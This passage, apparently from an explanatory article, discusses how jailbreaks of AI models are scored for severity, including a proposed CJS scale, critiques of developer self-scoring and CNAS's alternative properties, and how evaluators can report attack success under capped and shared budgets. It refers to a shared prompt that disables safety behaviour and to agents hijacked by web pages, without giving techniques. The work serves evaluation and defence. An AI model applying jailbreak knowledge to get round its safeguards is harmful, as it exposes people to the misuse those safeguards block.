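Capability gain corresponds to the weight h in the calculation above. A jailbreak with no capability gain gets CJS-0 whatever its other properties. Amazon's finding would therefore be rated CJS-0 if Anthropic is right that it gave attackers nothing new.

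The baseline for capability gain changes as other tools improve. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw before then would have been serious, but today it would be rated CJS-0 because every scanner can detect the flaw. At the other end of the scale, Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes a CJS-4 example, a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks.

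Adding the scores makes sense if each point multiplies the risk by a similar amount, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original quantities. But a sum can understate the risk when most of it comes from one property. For example, a secret, laborious technique that finds one critical flaw in widely used software might get the highest score for capability gain and almost nothing for the other three properties. Anthropic's draft therefore treats the calculated level as a minimum, which assessors can raise if they judge a single output to be severe enough, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.

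Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* criticises the scale for ignoring where the model is deployed. The same jailbreak is much more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot. The article compares the scale to CVSS, a common severity score for software flaws that doesn't consider whether anyone is exploiting the flaw or whether the system is exposed. Partly for this reason, the US cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped using CVSS scores to set repair deadlines for federal agencies.

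Resilient Cyber objects to developers scoring jailbreaks of their own models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also object, arguing that developers have an incentive to understate severity. They support a shared scale but want independent experts to hear appeals. They also want scales for other catastrophic risks, such as chemical and biological weapons.

A separate dispute over Fable 5 shows how much a finding depends on who decides what counts as a jailbreak. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator published screenshots as evidence of a jailbreak. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the screenshots didn't demonstrate one, because a true jailbreak would have to bypass the model's core safeguards and provide meaningful assistance. A developer using that definition can dismiss a finding before anyone scores it.

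CNAS, a Washington think tank, proposes its own four properties: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Universality, unlocks and diffusion roughly match breadth, capability gain and discoverability. Depth is new, and describes whether a jailbreak works in a single exchange, a longer conversation or an extended agent task. Depth matters for harms that require many steps, because a jailbreak that fails after one answer is of limited use there. CNAS would have the US government assess severity through a standing process instead of leaving it to developers.

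### Reporting more than one shape

When a model will face several kinds of attacker, no single shape gives the whole picture, but one set of tests can often support several results. The most useful figures for the four deployments are quite different:

| Deployment | Main result | Needed to interpret it |
|---|---|---|
| Mass-produced abuse | Average number of successes per campaign, counting repeats | Attempts a campaign can make before detection |
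| Biological weapon | Effort needed to get usable help with every step | Accuracy of the answers, and which step was hardest |
| Web page read by an agent | Share of unseen tasks hijacked at the first attempt | Effort allowed for rehearsal, and what the agent can access |
| Image filter | Chance that a given image passes, and chance that any image from a collection passes | Uploads per account, and number of accounts |

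For a general-purpose model, an evaluator could report a capped success rate at several sizes, along with the result for a shared budget of the same total size. The evaluator should report the shared-budget result for both an attacker who knows the model's weak spots and one who has to find them. A large gap between the two would mean the model's safety depends partly on keeping its weaknesses secret. The evaluator should also name the kind of request on which the model is weakest and explain what an attacker would gain from it, so readers can tell a minor weakness from a dangerous one.

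If the shapes rank two systems differently, the evaluator can report how common each type of attacker would have to be for the choice of system to change. Gilmer and colleagues recommend a similar comparison for image classifiers. In their example, a defended model is better than an undefended one only if attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time.

The same calculation works for the two image classifiers whose ranking reversed between shapes. Model A was 100% accurate under the cap and 9.1% under the shared budget, while Model B was 50% and 25% accurate. If a share w of attackers can move effort freely, the models are equally accurate when

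$$100(1-w)+9.1w=50(1-w)+25w$$

which gives w ≈ 0.76. Someone who expects fewer than 76% of attackers to have a shared budget should choose Model A. This is easier to use than two conflicting rankings, because the reader only has to decide whether the true share is likely to be above or below 76%.

Reporting both shapes also helps check the test itself. If a system appears safer under a shared budget than under a cap of the same size, the attack must have been poor. Gilmer and colleagues call this "hardness inversion" and treat it as evidence of an incomplete evaluation.

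Evaluators can help readers most by publishing the number of attempts and successes for each request, with the text of dangerous requests removed. They should also state which limits on the attacker the provider enforces and which the evaluators only assumed. Then, if the provider changes its rate limits or gets better at linking accounts, readers can recalculate the results without rerunning the attacks, as long as the model and the attacks stay the same.
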